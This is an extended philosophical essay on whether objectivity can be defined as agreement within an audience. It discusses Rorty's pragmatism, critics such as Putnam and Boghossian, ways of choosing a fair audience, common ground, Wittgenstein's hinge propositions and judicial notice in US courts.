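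A pragmatist can accept all this. Gronda, in *Normativity and Objectivity*, agrees with Rorty that people set their own norms and that nothing in the world can compel them to talk in a particular way. Gronda also thinks objectivity is always relative to a practice. Someone who asks when the sun will rise because they want to go for a walk has no use for the reply that the sun doesn't rise, or for an answer in milliseconds. But once people have decided what to do with a thing, it isn't up to them whether it will work. To break a glass, they need something hard enough, such as a stone, and no amount of agreement will make a cushion work. Gronda calls such constraints "objectivity". This account keeps most of what Rorty wanted, including the rejection of the view from nowhere, without putting agreement in the place of the world.

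Rorty's premise also causes trouble for agreement. We can compare a belief with an audience's opinion only by way of other beliefs, about what people said, whether they meant it, and whether we heard them properly. If this prevents us from checking a belief against the temperature, it also prevents us from checking it against the opinions of the other four people in the room. First Things reports that Putnam saw this difficulty and held that "the very notion of solidarity requires commonsense realism" about the people one is in solidarity with. Anyone who counts how many people accept a claim relies on ordinary facts about those people and can miscount.

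Testing beliefs against other beliefs also doesn't require testing them against other people's. One person with three good instruments can compare their readings alone. Rorty could reply that justification needs a language, and a language belongs to a community. But Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom Rorty often cited as an ally, distinguished agreement in language from agreement in opinions. Five people who all understand degrees Celsius, for example, can still disagree about how warm it is.

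Rorty thought that people had to choose between solidarity and objectivity. Axtell (2016), in *The Cartesian Anxiety and the View from Nowhere*, describes a diagnosis by another pragmatist, Richard Bernstein, that may explain why. Bernstein thought that many philosophers had inherited from Descartes a fear that knowledge either has a fixed foundation or collapses into "intellectual and moral chaos". Those who believe this but can't find a foundation tend to swing to the opposite extreme, which Axtell calls "boomerang relativism". Axtell also warns against dismissing a philosopher's view by guessing at the motives behind it. That seems right, and it is unnecessary in Rorty's case because the gaps in his argument are visible without a diagnosis.

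### Relativism and self-refutation

Rorty's critics usually called the position relativism. He replied that nobody holds relativism, which he took to be the view that every belief is as good as every other. He preferred the word "ethnocentrism", meaning that people have to argue from the standards of the community that brought them up, which in his case was the liberal West. They don't have to say that other communities' standards are just as good, since that would require comparing the communities from outside all of them, and nobody can do that, including relativists. So Rorty could say that Galileo was right without adding "by our standards".

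The philosopher Susan Haack called this tribalism rather than relativism. Tartaglia thinks it's both. Rorty never treats Galileo and Bellarmine as equals, but he appeals to an audience, Galileo's heirs, to explain why Galileo's view is justified, and suggests that those heirs might have had other standards if Bellarmine had won. In one of his last lectures, Rorty accepted the name "relativist" without explanation and without changing his position.

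Putnam's more serious charge was that Rorty's position undermines itself. Rorty holds that society's agreement, rather than any relation to the world, justifies beliefs. If this is true whatever anyone thinks about it, then Rorty is describing justification from a standpoint that he says nobody can occupy. In Putnam's phrase, he is saying that "from a God's-Eye View there is no God's-Eye View". If Rorty's account instead needs the same kind of justification as any other belief, then it is unjustified by its own test, because most people think that the world justifies many of their beliefs and so society doesn't agree with the account.

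Rorty responded by no longer claiming that the account was correct and instead offering it as a reform, one of several "suggestions about what we should try". People now find it convenient to say that the world justifies beliefs, but they might find it more convenient to stop. Tartaglia, though sympathetic to Rorty, thinks this was a miscalculation. The arguments from Sellars and Quine aren't about convenience, so Rorty could no longer use them. A person could also agree that society would be better off believing Rorty's account and still think it false, just as a society might benefit from a false belief in immortality. Only someone who already accepts the account will think that its usefulness settles whether it's justified.

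Putnam also objected to Rorty's idea that new ways of talking are better if they come to seem clearly better than the old ones. If a neofascist movement took over, he argued, its supporters would come to think they were coping better, and they would be wrong.

Tartaglia believes that Rorty had a better defence available, which separates two parts of his account. Individual beliefs are justified when they fit with a person's other beliefs, and whole systems of belief survive because they help societies deal with the world. On this reading, presumably, Rorty can argue well for an unpopular conclusion by starting from what people already accept. This is a more convincing reply to Putnam. It also means that someone can be justified in a belief that nearly everyone around them rejects, so justification can't be a matter of how many people hold the belief.

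Something similar happens with Boghossian's version of the charge. A relativist says that Galileo's observations justify the new astronomy only according to certain standards. But those standards consist of general principles, such as that if something looks a certain way under good conditions, one has some reason to believe it is that way. This principle is itself a claim about what justifies a belief, and it isn't relative to any standards. A relativist who thinks all such unqualified claims are false must think their own standards are false, and it's hard to see why they would go on accepting them. Tartaglia answers that the principles are instructions about what to believe for particular purposes, which differ between communities. This probably saves relativism from contradiction. But a community that wants its ships to come home can't make a method of navigation work by agreeing that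 it does.

Rorty's ethnocentric answer partly succeeds. It shows that someone can reject the view from nowhere without treating all communities as equals, and can argue from their own standards without a theory of everyone's. It does less to relieve the worry that people from different communities have no rational way to settle a conflict. Rorty advised comparing the two ways of life in detail and hoping that the other side finds one of them more attractive.

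Rorty's advice to argue from the standards of one's own community undermines his own view of agreement most of all. His community thinks that majorities can be wrong, that a dissenter with better evidence ought to win, and that a good thermometer is a better guide to the temperature than a vote. Relativists rely on these standards themselves whenever they argue against most of their colleagues. Anyone who follows Rorty's advice therefore has to conclude that agreement alone doesn't justify a belief.

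The agreement definition can survive that conclusion because it is a proposal only about the word "objective", not about "justified" or "true". Most philosophers don't accept the definition, so by its own terms it isn't objective for an audience of philosophers. This is a little embarrassing for its supporters, but it isn't contradictory. An unsettled claim may still be true, and people can try out a use for a word before everyone has agreed to it.

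The bare version, on which a claim is objective if it is simply settled in a given audience at a given time, is therefore the one that deserves further testing. Its supporters don't have to deny that correspondence plays a part in inquiry. They should also leave Rorty's two commitments out of the definition, so that they can count the consensus of a small or bullied audience as objective and then ask what is wrong with it. But they lose Rorty's way of telling the cold room from the thermometer reading, and with it any protection against someone who picks the audience to suit the claim.

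## Choosing the audience

Rorty never made very clear who belongs to the group he calls "us". In a 2019 Econlib post, the economist Scott Sumner, who accepts Rorty's view of truth, quotes his line that truth is what your contemporaries let you get away with saying, then asks, "But which public? Everyone? College professors who are Rorty's peers?" A reviewer in The New York Review of Books had the same difficulty. Rorty insisted that people think from within the traditions of their period, but the period was sometimes that of "modern Western man" and at least once "human thought since 1600". Anyone who uses the agreement definition has to answer Sumner's question, because different audiences can reach different verdicts.

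### One claim, four publics

Sumner imagines going back to 2008, before physicists had found a particle called the Higgs boson, and asking how likely they were to announce its discovery within ten years. (They announced it in 2012.) One could ask an average individual, average everyone's answers, or average the answers of all physicists with a doctorate. One could also set up a market in contracts that pay a dollar if the discovery comes and nothing if it doesn't, and read the price as a probability. Sumner expects that over hundreds of such questions the market would do slightly better than the physicists. The price would reflect all the useful information, including how far to trust each physicist, even though traders aren't cleverer.

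Sumner wants to know which public makes the best forecasts. Applying the agreement definition requires finding out which publics consider the matter settled. A simpler example is the claim that the Higgs boson exists, with θ set to 0.9. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Audience | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| One convinced physicist | 1 of 1 accepts: objective | 1 of 1 accepts: objective |
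| 1,000 members of the public | 50 accept: not objective | 400 accept: not objective |
| 1,000 physicists | 700 accept: not objective | 980 accept: objective |
| Traders | The price is 75 cents: no share to read off | The contracts have paid out and trading is over |

The particle was the same for every audience. Agreement among the public is low because most people have no opinion about it, not because they deny it exists. Hardly any specialised claim will be objective if the audience is the whole population, however good the evidence, while an audience of one enthusiast makes anything that person is sure of objective.

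The market doesn't fit the formula. A price of 75 cents could come from traders who each think the discovery 75 per cent likely, none of whom has settled the question. Richer traders can also move the price more. Another commenter, Jonathan Seed, said that in a market on national income he would bet on a fall to protect his shares, which would push the price away from what people believed. Markets also attract people who disagree with the current price, since that is usually why people trade. That may be good for forecasting, but it makes a price a poor measure of agreement. Averages have a similar problem. Among a hundred people, an average probability of 0.95 could mean that 95 are certain the claim is true and five are certain it's false, or that all of them have a slight doubt.

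Sumner also notes that societies already give different decisions to different publics: individuals choose their own shoes, voters choose a president, experts set interest rates and markets set asset prices. This is more useful than the ranking because it suggests choosing an audience by what people need the answer for, but it doesn't settle every case. For example, Sumner would use markets for moral questions too, and David Henderson objected in the comments that people can't learn what is moral from a forecast of what people will ban.

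### Particular and universal audiences

The philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his co-author Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca built a theory of argument around audiences in *The New Rhetoric*, first published in French in 1958. They define an audience as the people a speaker wants to influence, who may not be the people in the room. A member of parliament, for instance, may be addressing the voters at home. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca call an argument "persuasive" if the speaker claims only that it holds for a particular audience, such as the members of one party, and "convincing" if the speaker claims that every rational being should accept it. The universal audience consists of all rational beings.

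Philosophers address the universal audience even though they expect few readers, because they think that anyone who understood their reasons would have to agree. Nobody can poll this audience, so a speaker claims its agreement as a matter of right rather than observing it as a fact about people.

On this theory, a fact is a statement that a speaker can treat as agreed on by the universal audience, so nobody needs to defend it. "Settled" means nearly the same thing in the agreement definition. A statement loses this status when someone in the audience doubts it, or when people join who don't accept it and whom the others recognise as able to judge. A bare denial may just look silly, so a challenger will usually argue that the statement conflicts with other facts, or that it was only ever the conclusion of a weak argument. A fact can lose its status even when it is defended successfully, because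 it then depends on how good the defence was.

Suppose a hundred people in a concert hall accept that the thermometer on the wall is right, and a heating engineer comes in and says that the dial looks stuck. For Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, the reading is no longer a fact and somebody has to argue for it. Under the agreement definition, the share of people who agree drops from 1 to 100/101, or about 0.99, and the reading stays objective. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's answer seems better, since the engineer probably knows something that the others don't. But their rule works only if the others admit that the engineer is competent, and they can always refuse to if they want to keep the fact.

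They also noticed that a speaker can enlarge the audience for a claim by making it vaguer. Nearly everyone accepts that justice is good, but only particular groups accept a specific claim about what justice requires in taxing inheritances. Anyone who wants a claim to count as objective therefore has a reason to keep it vague.

The usual objection to the universal audience is that speakers imagine it to suit themselves. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca largely admit this, citing the sociologist Vilfredo Pareto's observation that people who appeal to a universal consensus have often just generalised from their own intuition. According to McMaster University's notes on the book, speakers who fail to convince real people can disqualify the objectors or, if there are too many of them, appeal to an elite audience instead. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002), a conference paper, finds that the notion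 wavers between a factual universality that nobody can reach and a universality of right that concerns only "some happy few" among the well-read.

The best reply is that speakers have to build their imagined audience from what they know about real people, and in a way that overcomes the disagreements they are aware of. A politician who makes conflicting promises to landlords and tenants will regret it when an opponent reads out both. Dismissing objectors as stupid or abnormal works only while they are few and unimpressive, and after that it makes the speaker look ridiculous. So real audiences can correct an imagined one. The McMaster notes add that it is fair to ask critics who call the standard relativistic for a better one that still fits the variety of arguments people use.

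This is good advice for speakers, but it doesn't identify an audience whose agreement can be counted, as the definition requires. A contributor to the notes points out that an arguer can be wrong about both the people being addressed and what is reasonable, so even the universal audience the arguer imagines can accept a bad argument. Users of the definition can take from the theory the habit of asking which competent outsiders might reject the claim if they joined the audience.

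In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates is content with an audience of one. He tells Callicles that once the two of them agree on a point they needn't test it further, because Callicles is knowledgeable, isn't timid and wouldn't deceive a friend. Callicles's agreement matters only because he meets all three conditions. Helen Longino sets similar conditions for a whole community.

### Longino's four conditions

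In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. Suppose researchers find that people exposed to a certain hormone behave in a certain way. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that hormones regulate such processes and aren't just by-products of them. Researchers seldom state assumptions like this, and when everyone in a group makes the same one, nobody notices it. Longino concludes that testing a hypothesis against data isn't enough to justify it. People with other points of view must also have had a chance to criticise the hypothesis, the data and the assumptions that connect them.

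This criticism is effective only if the community meets four conditions. It must have venues for criticism, such as journals that print replies. This excludes an institute where everyone agrees because nobody may publish an objection. It must also have uptake, which means that members respond to criticism and sometimes change their views. A ministry that holds a public consultation and ignores the answers has a venue but no uptake.

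The community also needs public standards, which include its aims, methods, background assumptions and ethical rules. Members appeal to these standards when they criticise one another, and can criticise the standards too. This requirement excludes leaders who change the test after seeing the result, and critics who attack a rival's work without saying what would satisfy them. The last condition is "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. It excludes a seminar in which the professor wins every argument because of their position. Because the equality is tempered, the community can still give less weight to people who know nothing about the subject.

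The weak point of Longino's "tempered equality" of intellectual authority is the tempering. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, a largely admiring discussion of her work, complains that she only hints at how to do it, although letting the uninformed vote would be a serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks who is supposed to share authority equally, and whether non-scientists should have as much as trained scientists.

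The audience can also be too narrow, as an example from Kitcher shows. Before the 1970s, researchers who studied dominance in primates concentrated on aggression between males. When women entered the field in large numbers, they showed that apparently subordinate males could reproduce very successfully by "making friends" with females. The earlier researchers could have agreed unanimously about dominance even though none of them had proposed the better account.

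Kitcher distinguishes the primate case from one in which the accepted results are accurate but serve only some people's interests, as when medical research neglects infectious diseases that kill mainly the poor. The remedy for that neglect is to change who decides what to study. Only the primate case is a reason to change whose acceptance counts in the agreement definition, because neglecting malaria doesn't make a true claim about heart disease less objective.

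Longino's conditions bring in a standard beyond agreement. Like Rorty's preference for persuasion over force, they favour a community that answers its critics over one that silences them. The obvious reason is that answering critics exposes mistakes, and a mistake here can't just mean a departure from what the community accepts. Longino can admit this because, as Kitcher reads her, she thinks science aims at representations that conform to reality, with conformity understood as a broadened version of correspondence. Statements conform by being true, and maps and models conform by fitting what they represent in the respects that matter to their users.

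A defender of the agreement definition could say that people have agreed on the conditions, but would then have to say which people, and whether that audience met the conditions. It would be better to admit that the conditions rest on a concern for truth and use them only to choose the audience. Anyone can check, for example, whether a journal prints replies without knowing which of its articles are true. Objectivity would still be measured by counting how many people in the audience agree, but supporters of the definition could no longer say that agreement explains why some audiences deserve more attention than others.

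Even in a community that meets all four conditions, everyone can make the same mistake. Longino points out that assumptions shared by every member escape criticism, and may grow stronger because they seem to have survived it. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, which requires surviving criticism from every point of view inside the community, from broad justification, which also includes points of view outside it. Broad justification is never complete, because the people who could spot a shared assumption may live too far away or not have been born yet. (The pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce appealed to an unlimited community of inquirers for this reason.) Under the agreement definition, an audience should therefore include some people who are likely to start from different assumptions, and its verdict should be recorded with a date.

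### Picking members because they agree

Under this definition, the quickest way to make a claim objective is to count only the people who accept it. Hardly anyone does this openly. More often, the audience is chosen by a test that sounds neutral but that people pass or fail because of what they already think.

Suppose the council in a town of 1,000 adults wants to call it an objective fact that an old bridge is safe. Only 620 adults accept this, a share of 0.62, which is well short of 0.9. A councillor suggests asking only people with real experience of the bridge, the 500 who cross it every day. Of these, 490 accept that it is safe, so the share is 0.98. But people who think the bridge is dangerous drive the long way round. Only 130 of the 500 adults who don't cross it daily think it's safe, and many of those 500 would cross it daily if they trusted it. The councillor's choice of audience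 therefore largely selects people by their opinion of the bridge, even though nobody was asked for an opinion beforehand.

Expertise is harder to judge, because a fair test of competence can also favour one opinion. Engineers who know how steel fails may agree that the bridge is safe because they are right, or because they all trained under one professor who failed anyone who disagreed. In both cases an outsider sees a qualified group with a high share in agreement. It helps to ask whether a person could have qualified while rejecting the claim, and whether anyone has. A body that has expelled three members for doubting that the bridge is safe shouldn't count as an audience for the question until it readmits them, or at least shows that it would have expelled them for other faults even if they had thought the bridge safe.

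Membership in the audience must not depend on the belief whose objectivity is in question, but it can depend on other beliefs. Someone who thinks that steel is a kind of wood can't help to assess a steel bridge, and can be excluded because that belief is about something else and can be tested separately.

### Galileo's audience and Bellarmine's

Two audiences can also reach opposite answers even when nobody chose their members to get a particular result. If Cardinal Bellarmine's colleagues agreed that the earth stands still and Galileo's followers agreed that it moves, each claim was objective for its own audience. Both sides could truthfully call their claim objective, so doing so didn't help settle the dispute.

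One might try to break the tie by joining the two audiences, but the result would then depend on their sizes. If each side has a hundred people who all keep their opinions, each claim gets a share of 0.5 and neither is objective for the two hundred, which seems reasonable. If Bellarmine's side has 950 people and Galileo's has 50, "the earth stands still" gets 0.95 only because Bellarmine's side is larger.

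Rorty thought that Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine had no shared rule of evidence, and he in effect let Galileo's heirs judge between them. He asked what could show that their dispute differed in kind from the one between Kerensky and Lenin in revolutionary Russia, or the one between the Royal Academy painters and the Bloomsbury group around 1910. The trouble with choosing this audience is that they are Galileo's heirs because his side won. Later astronomers are worth trusting because they have far better evidence than either man had, and being Galileo's heirs adds nothing to that reason.

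In *Fear of Knowledge*, Boghossian begins his criticism of Rorty by making the case for relativism as strong as possible. Galileo relied on three basic principles: trust what you see in suitable conditions, accept what follows from what you are justified in believing, and expect patterns you have observed often enough to continue. On this account, Bellarmine had an extra principle, which was to give weight to what the Bible reveals, including about the heavens. He would have to cite the Bible to justify that principle, but Galileo would also, sooner or later, have to use his eyes to justify trusting them. Since each man can defend his principles only by relying on them, neither seems to have a better claim.

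One of Boghossian's two answers is that people are entitled to use the principles they already have without first proving them. They have reason to doubt those principles only if they meet a real alternative that is coherent, differs in its fundamentals and has an impressive record. Being unable to justify their principles to an imaginary opponent is not a reason to give them up.

Boghossian's other answer is that Bellarmine had no such alternative. Bellarmine trusted his eyes when they showed him that the sun was shining or the moon was half full. If he trusted his eyes about the heavens in those cases and the Bible in others, he needed a relevant difference between the cases, and Boghossian thinks he had none. The coherent reading is that Bellarmine thought there was ordinary evidence that God had inspired the Bible. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews judged Boghossian's whole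 critique of Rorty-style relativism "powerful and on the whole highly effective".

It works less well on Bellarmine. MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, points out that principles of this kind support only provisional conclusions, and that people have to weigh the principles against one another. Everyone sometimes disbelieves their eyes because past experience leads them to expect something else, and nobody calls that incoherent. Someone who also trusts revelation will weigh things differently, for instance by demanding more observations before accepting a conclusion that contradicts the Bible, and the principles don't determine how many observations are enough.

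MacFarlane suggests treating Galileo and Bellarmine as starting from different probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, a person's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the telescope evidence favours a moving earth by 20 to 1 (these numbers are also invented). If Galileo began at even odds, he ends at 20 to 1 in favour, or about 95 per cent. If Bellarmine began at 1,000 to 1 against, he ends at 50 to 1 against, or about 2 per cent. Both applied the same rule to the same evidence, and MacFarlane concludes that they are equally justified, given their starting points.

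This is a form of relativism, but a fairly mild one, because more evidence can close the gap. Two more independent findings of the same strength would bring Bellarmine to 8 to 1 in favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the theorems about converging opinions concern the long run and don't directly apply to a limited set of real data. Closing the gap also depends on the two men agreeing how strong each finding is, but the instrument was new and this was part of what they disputed.

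The history supports this picture. Boghossian repeats a story that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, reply that he did look, and also asked the expert astronomers at the Jesuit college in Rome for their opinion. In their view, Bellarmine and Galileo shared their basic principles but disagreed about how to weigh them in a new situation. They think both ways of proceeding were equally rational, and that no absolute fact makes one of them the most rational. They may be right, but their conclusion is about how to inquire, not about the earth.

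Bellarmine did much of what someone choosing an audience should do. He consulted competent people and didn't rely on theologians alone. But even a fairly chosen audience of experts might have settled on the wrong answer, if the philosopher Paul Feyerabend is right. He argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the Church had the better case by the scientific standards of its time. Telescopes were unreliable for looking at the sky, and nobody could detect the small shift in the positions of the stars that a moving earth should produce.

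When two audiences disagree, it's often more useful to look for a narrower claim that is settled in both than to decide which audience counts. Bellarmine and Galileo both accepted that the new astronomy correctly predicted the movements of the heavens. That claim was a good candidate for being objective for both audiences, and it gave them a shared starting point.

### Naming the audience in advance

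Most of these troubles come from choosing an audience after finding out what it thinks. Someone who names the audience first can still choose badly, but can't choose it to get a particular result.

The choice of audience should start from the purpose of the question. Gronda (2020), in *Language, objectivity, and public inquiry*, argues that the way people define a problem determines whose knowledge they need to solve it. If they treat the Covid-19 pandemic as a purely medical problem, success means suppressing the disease, and the knowledge they need is medical. If they treat its medical and social sides as inseparable, citizens may know things that the solution depends on, and they belong among the inquirers. Being affected by a problem isn't enough to belong. Gronda allows that it might be best to leave the choice of a tax system to economists, although everyone pays tax. The danger is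 that whoever defines the problem also chooses the audience, so the definition has to be public too.

The following rules would prevent the worst abuses:

1. Write down the exact claim and what people will use the answer for, and don't make the claim vaguer later to win more support.
2. Choose a test of membership that someone could apply without knowing what anyone thinks of the claim, and check that people don't pass or fail it because of what they think of the claim.
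3. If competence matters, test it on other questions whose answers are already known.
4. Fix the date and the threshold, and let nobody remove a member for dissenting.
5. Name at least one group of competent outsiders who are likely to start from different assumptions, and report their share separately, so that a large group can't swamp a small one.
6. Before counting, ask someone who expects the opposite result whether the audience is fair.

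In the town with the bridge, the council would first have to replace "the bridge is safe" with something like "the bridge can carry a twenty-tonne lorry". It could then name as its audience every engineer on the national register on 1 March who has inspected a steel bridge in the past ten years, and set the threshold for agreement at 0.9. It would report separately on engineers from abroad who trained under different building codes. The residents could have a say in how much risk they are willing to accept for a shorter drive, which is a different question. If only six in ten of the engineers accepted the claim, the council would have to announce that the claim wasn't objective for this audience, and couldn't look for other engineers.

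## Marking off what is open to debate

The engineers on the register can argue about whether the bridge will carry a twenty-tonne lorry because they don't also argue about what a tonne is, whether steel bends under load, or whether the bridge was there last week. If they had to prove all of that first, they would never get to the question about the lorry. Every audience needs a scope of debate, meaning that it treats some questions as open and either takes the rest as settled or refuses to consider them. The agreement definition depends on where the audience draws that line, because people no longer feel they have to defend a settled claim. This may be because nobody could reasonably doubt the claim or because nobody is allowed to, and the share of people who accept it can be the same in both cases.

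### What speakers take for granted together

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, analyses the background that people in a conversation take for granted. In the simplest case, a claim is common ground if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Let B₁(p) mean that everyone in the group believes p, and let Bₙ₊₁(p) mean that everyone believes Bₙ(p). Then p is common ground when Bₙ(p) is true for every n. (Some philosophers doubt that anyone has infinitely many beliefs, and stop after a few levels.)

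The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows why the extra levels matter. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, both men have the news, but neither knows the other has it. If she sends them a joint message, the news becomes common ground between them, and either can suggest dinner without explaining why.

The agreement definition depends only on the first level, which is whether each person accepts the claim. Suppose each of the five people in the room reads the thermometer while the others aren't looking. All five accept that the air is 19 degrees, so the share who accept it is 1, but each would still expect to have to explain the number to the others. Once somebody reads it aloud and nobody objects, they can all build on it. Supporters of the definition could require that people also know about their agreement,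 which would fit the phrase "needing no further defence" rather well. But then a claim that everyone accepts could fail to be objective just because people were wrong about whether the others accepted it.

A claim can also be common ground without being settled. Stalnaker points out that people may take something for granted as a temporary assumption, or even as a pretence that everyone recognises. The engineers might assume for an afternoon that the lorry's weight rests evenly on its wheels, though none of them believes it. Common ground can also be false, as in the encyclopedia's example, where Fred and Barney take for granted that Napoleon was Greek.

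People often add to the common ground without any argument. Someone says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Her colleagues may not have known that she had a sister, but they don't ask for proof. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. Pagin (2007), in *Supplement to Assertion*, gives Lewis's own example, in which a listener hears that the cat has gone upstairs and assumes that there is a cat. Accommodation is harmless in these cases, but less so when a resident asks at a public meeting why the council hid the inspector's report. If an official starts explaining the reasons, the claim that the council hid the report enters the common ground, so anyone who wants to keep that claim open to debate has to interrupt.

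### Hinges

Common ground can change within a minute, but Ludwig Wittgenstein was interested in things that people hardly ever question. In *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the last year or two of his life, he argued that people can doubt some things only because they don't doubt others. He compared the things they don't doubt to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." A historian can doubt the date on a letter and check the paper, the ink and the events it mentions. If the historian also doubted that the earth existed a hundred years ago, none of these would be evidence about the date.

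Moyal-Sharrock, in *Animal in Epistemology*, argues that hinges are unreflective ways of acting rather than beliefs, and that they look like beliefs only after somebody has put them into words. For example, people sit on chairs without first concluding that chairs exist. If this is right, it's odd to describe a hinge as a claim that an audience has accepted. Nearly everyone would agree with it in a survey, but most would be considering it for the first time.

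Appeals to agreement also work differently when a claim is not open to debate. *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein imagines someone suggesting that our parents and grandparents may be wrong about the past. The natural reply is "How should all these people be wrong?" Wittgenstein asks whether that is an argument or "simply the rejection of an idea". The reply sounds like an appeal to the number of witnesses, but the person who gives it is refusing to open the question. They aren't weighing testimony and would not be moved by a few witnesses on the other side. Their refusal may be quite reasonable, but the unanimity isn't what makes it so.

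Wittgenstein compared hinges to a river-bed, the hardened claims along which the others flow, and thought that the bed could shift over time. Burwood (2023), in *The River-bed of Thoughts and Conceptual Change*, takes this to show that Wittgenstein did not think of the framework as eternal. Other people may have a different one now, and our successors may have a different one later. One of Wittgenstein's examples was that nobody had ever been on the moon, which he called certain partly because he thought physics ruled it out. Nobody had been there when he wrote, but he was wrong that physics made it impossible, and astronauts landed less than twenty years later.

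The argument from hinges shows that every inquiry has to take something for granted. It doesn't show that any particular claim has to be, so an audience can't protect a favourite belief just by pointing out that everybody has hinges. To tell whether a claim is a hinge, it helps to ask what people could still investigate if they doubted it. Engineers who doubt that the bridge is safe can still use all the same instruments and formulas to find out, so its safety isn't a hinge, however many residents treat it as one.

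### Facts that a court accepts without proof

Courts have to decide openly which claims need no defence. The committee that proposed the US federal *Rules of Evidence* borrows an example in its notes from the legal scholar Kenneth Davis. When a witness to a road accident says "car", the judge and jury assume that it had an engine, probably had four wheels, and didn't run on rails. Nobody proves any of this, and the committee remarks that a court can't build every case from scratch, the way Descartes tried to build a world from "I think, therefore I am".

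Most of these assumptions pass without comment. Rule 201 covers a more formal procedure called judicial notice. A court may accept a fact about the particular case without evidence if the fact is "not subject to reasonable dispute". A fact qualifies if people within the court's territory generally know it, or if the court can accurately and readily determine it from sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned".

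Barger (2013), in *Challenging Judicial Notice of Facts on the Internet*, describes a case involving both a generally known fact and one that most people would have to look up. A woman sued music companies for royalties on songs she said she had recorded with Elvis Presley in 1999. The judge looked online, found that Presley had died on 16 August 1977, mentioned the recent thirtieth anniversary of his death, and dismissed the case as frivolous. Presumably most people in the area knew that Presley was dead by 1999, but far fewer could have given the date. Another court, which Barger quotes, says that a generally known fact must be in "the unaided memory of the populace", and that if people would have to look it up, the court needs a good source.

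When a court takes notice of a fact because it is generally known, it comes close to defining objectivity as agreement within an audience. The audience is the people who live in the court's territory, so the same fact may qualify in one city and not in another. But a fact has to be true to be known, and a whole audience can believe something false. The judge treats widespread belief as a sign that nobody could reasonably dispute the fact. If everyone in a town believed that a local man was guilty, a court still couldn't take notice of his guilt.

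The route through sources doesn't require agreement on the fact. Suppose a trial depends on when the sun set on a particular evening eight years ago. Perhaps one resident in a thousand knows the time, but the judge can take it from an almanac. A supporter of the agreement definition might answer that nearly everyone trusts almanacs, so there is still agreement about the source. But, as with the thermometer, trusting the source doesn't determine the right answer, and a misprint would be a mistake even if every resident trusted the page. Under the rule, the source must also be one that no one could *reasonably* question, which is different from one that no one does question.

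One court that Barger quotes called taking notice of a fact "tantamount to directing a verdict" on that fact, because the other side loses the chance to bring evidence and question witnesses about it. Lawyers have an interest in establishing their own facts this way, and Notter (2025), in *Why Trial Lawyers Should Take Greater Notice of Rule 201*, recommends it to them as an underused shortcut. As a safeguard, the rule entitles a party who asks in time to a hearing on whether the fact is beyond dispute, even if the judge has already accepted it.

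In a civil case, the jury must then treat the fact as conclusive. The drafters wanted the same rule for criminal cases, reasoning that there is no right to a jury trial on matters beyond reasonable dispute. A committee of the House of Representatives thought this was contrary to the spirit of the constitutional right to a jury, and Congress left criminal juries free to disagree. The Ninth Circuit's *Judicial Notice*, a model instruction for judges in the western United States, has the judge tell jurors that they may accept the fact as true but "are not required to do so". A judge in a criminal case can therefore consider a fact beyond reasonable dispute and still let the jury doubt it.

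Judges also rely on many claims that wouldn't qualify under Rule 201. In 1958 the Supreme Court kept an old ban on one spouse testifying against the other, reasoning that such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. That claim about married people in general is open to dispute. The drafters deliberately left such claims outside the rule, because judges who could use only indisputable facts couldn't think about what the law should be. So a court's reliance on a claim doesn't show that the claim is beyond dispute, and the same is true of any other audience.

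### What the rules of chess leave to nobody

An almanac can be checked against the sky, but people made up all of chess, so chess is a harder test for anyone who thinks agreement isn't enough. If everyone agreed that rooks moved diagonally, they would. The rules are also a good example of hinges, since two players can argue about the best move only while neither questions how the rook moves.

But the players haven't agreed on everything that follows from the rules. Suppose White has a king on g1 and rooks on a6 and b5, Black has only a king, on e7, and it is White's turn. (Letters name the columns and numbers the rows.) White moves the rook from b5 to b7, where it attacks row 7. The other rook guards row 6, so the black king has to move to d8, e8 or f8. White then moves the rook from a6 to a8. This is checkmate in all three cases, because one rook covers row 8 and the other covers row 7.

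Whether White can force mate in a chess position doesn't depend on whether anyone has noticed. Suppose White can, but all thirty members of a chess club look at the board and agree that Black can escape. Under the agreement definition, "Black can escape" would be objective for the club, even though it is false by the club's own rules. There may also be a forced mate that neither player sees and that nobody accepts is there until somebody finds it years later in the record of the game. Members can change the rules, for example to let the king jump two squares when in trouble, but they would then be playing a different game.

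People have to apply the rules, so players must agree on what counts as moving along a row, or there would be no game. But they show this agreement in how they handle thousands of positions, not by voting on this one. Once the members have agreed on how rooks move, they have no further say in whether the king is trapped.

### Did Alice betray Bob?

Most disputes outside chess have less definite rules. An online discussion of Circling, a group practice in which people explore how they relate to one another, turned into a long argument about betrayal. Suppose Bob thinks Alice has betrayed him. People who like the practice said he should begin with "I feel alone" rather than "you betrayed me", because the accusation starts a fight about who gets to decide what happened.

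A critic replied that this pays too much attention to feelings and not enough to the facts. Either Alice betrayed Bob or she didn't, depending on what they had agreed, what each could expect, and what Alice then did. A fair-minded observer could look into all of this. If she did betray him, the gentle opening leaves him exposed to someone who may do it again. If she didn't, the accusation may damage a friendship they could have repaired. Bob can't choose sensibly between the two openings without a view about whether she betrayed him.

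Another participant answered that betrayal is a meaning people give to actions. If Alice and Bob have agreed to be monogamous and that cheating would be a betrayal, the case is clear. But people will disagree if the two have been on one date and never discussed monogamy, or if Alice has merely watched a film that Bob was looking forward to seeing with her. Bob may feel betrayed even if he grants that Alice broke no promise. The critic replied that people can also argue about whether a palm is a tree, but there are still facts about what is growing in the garden.

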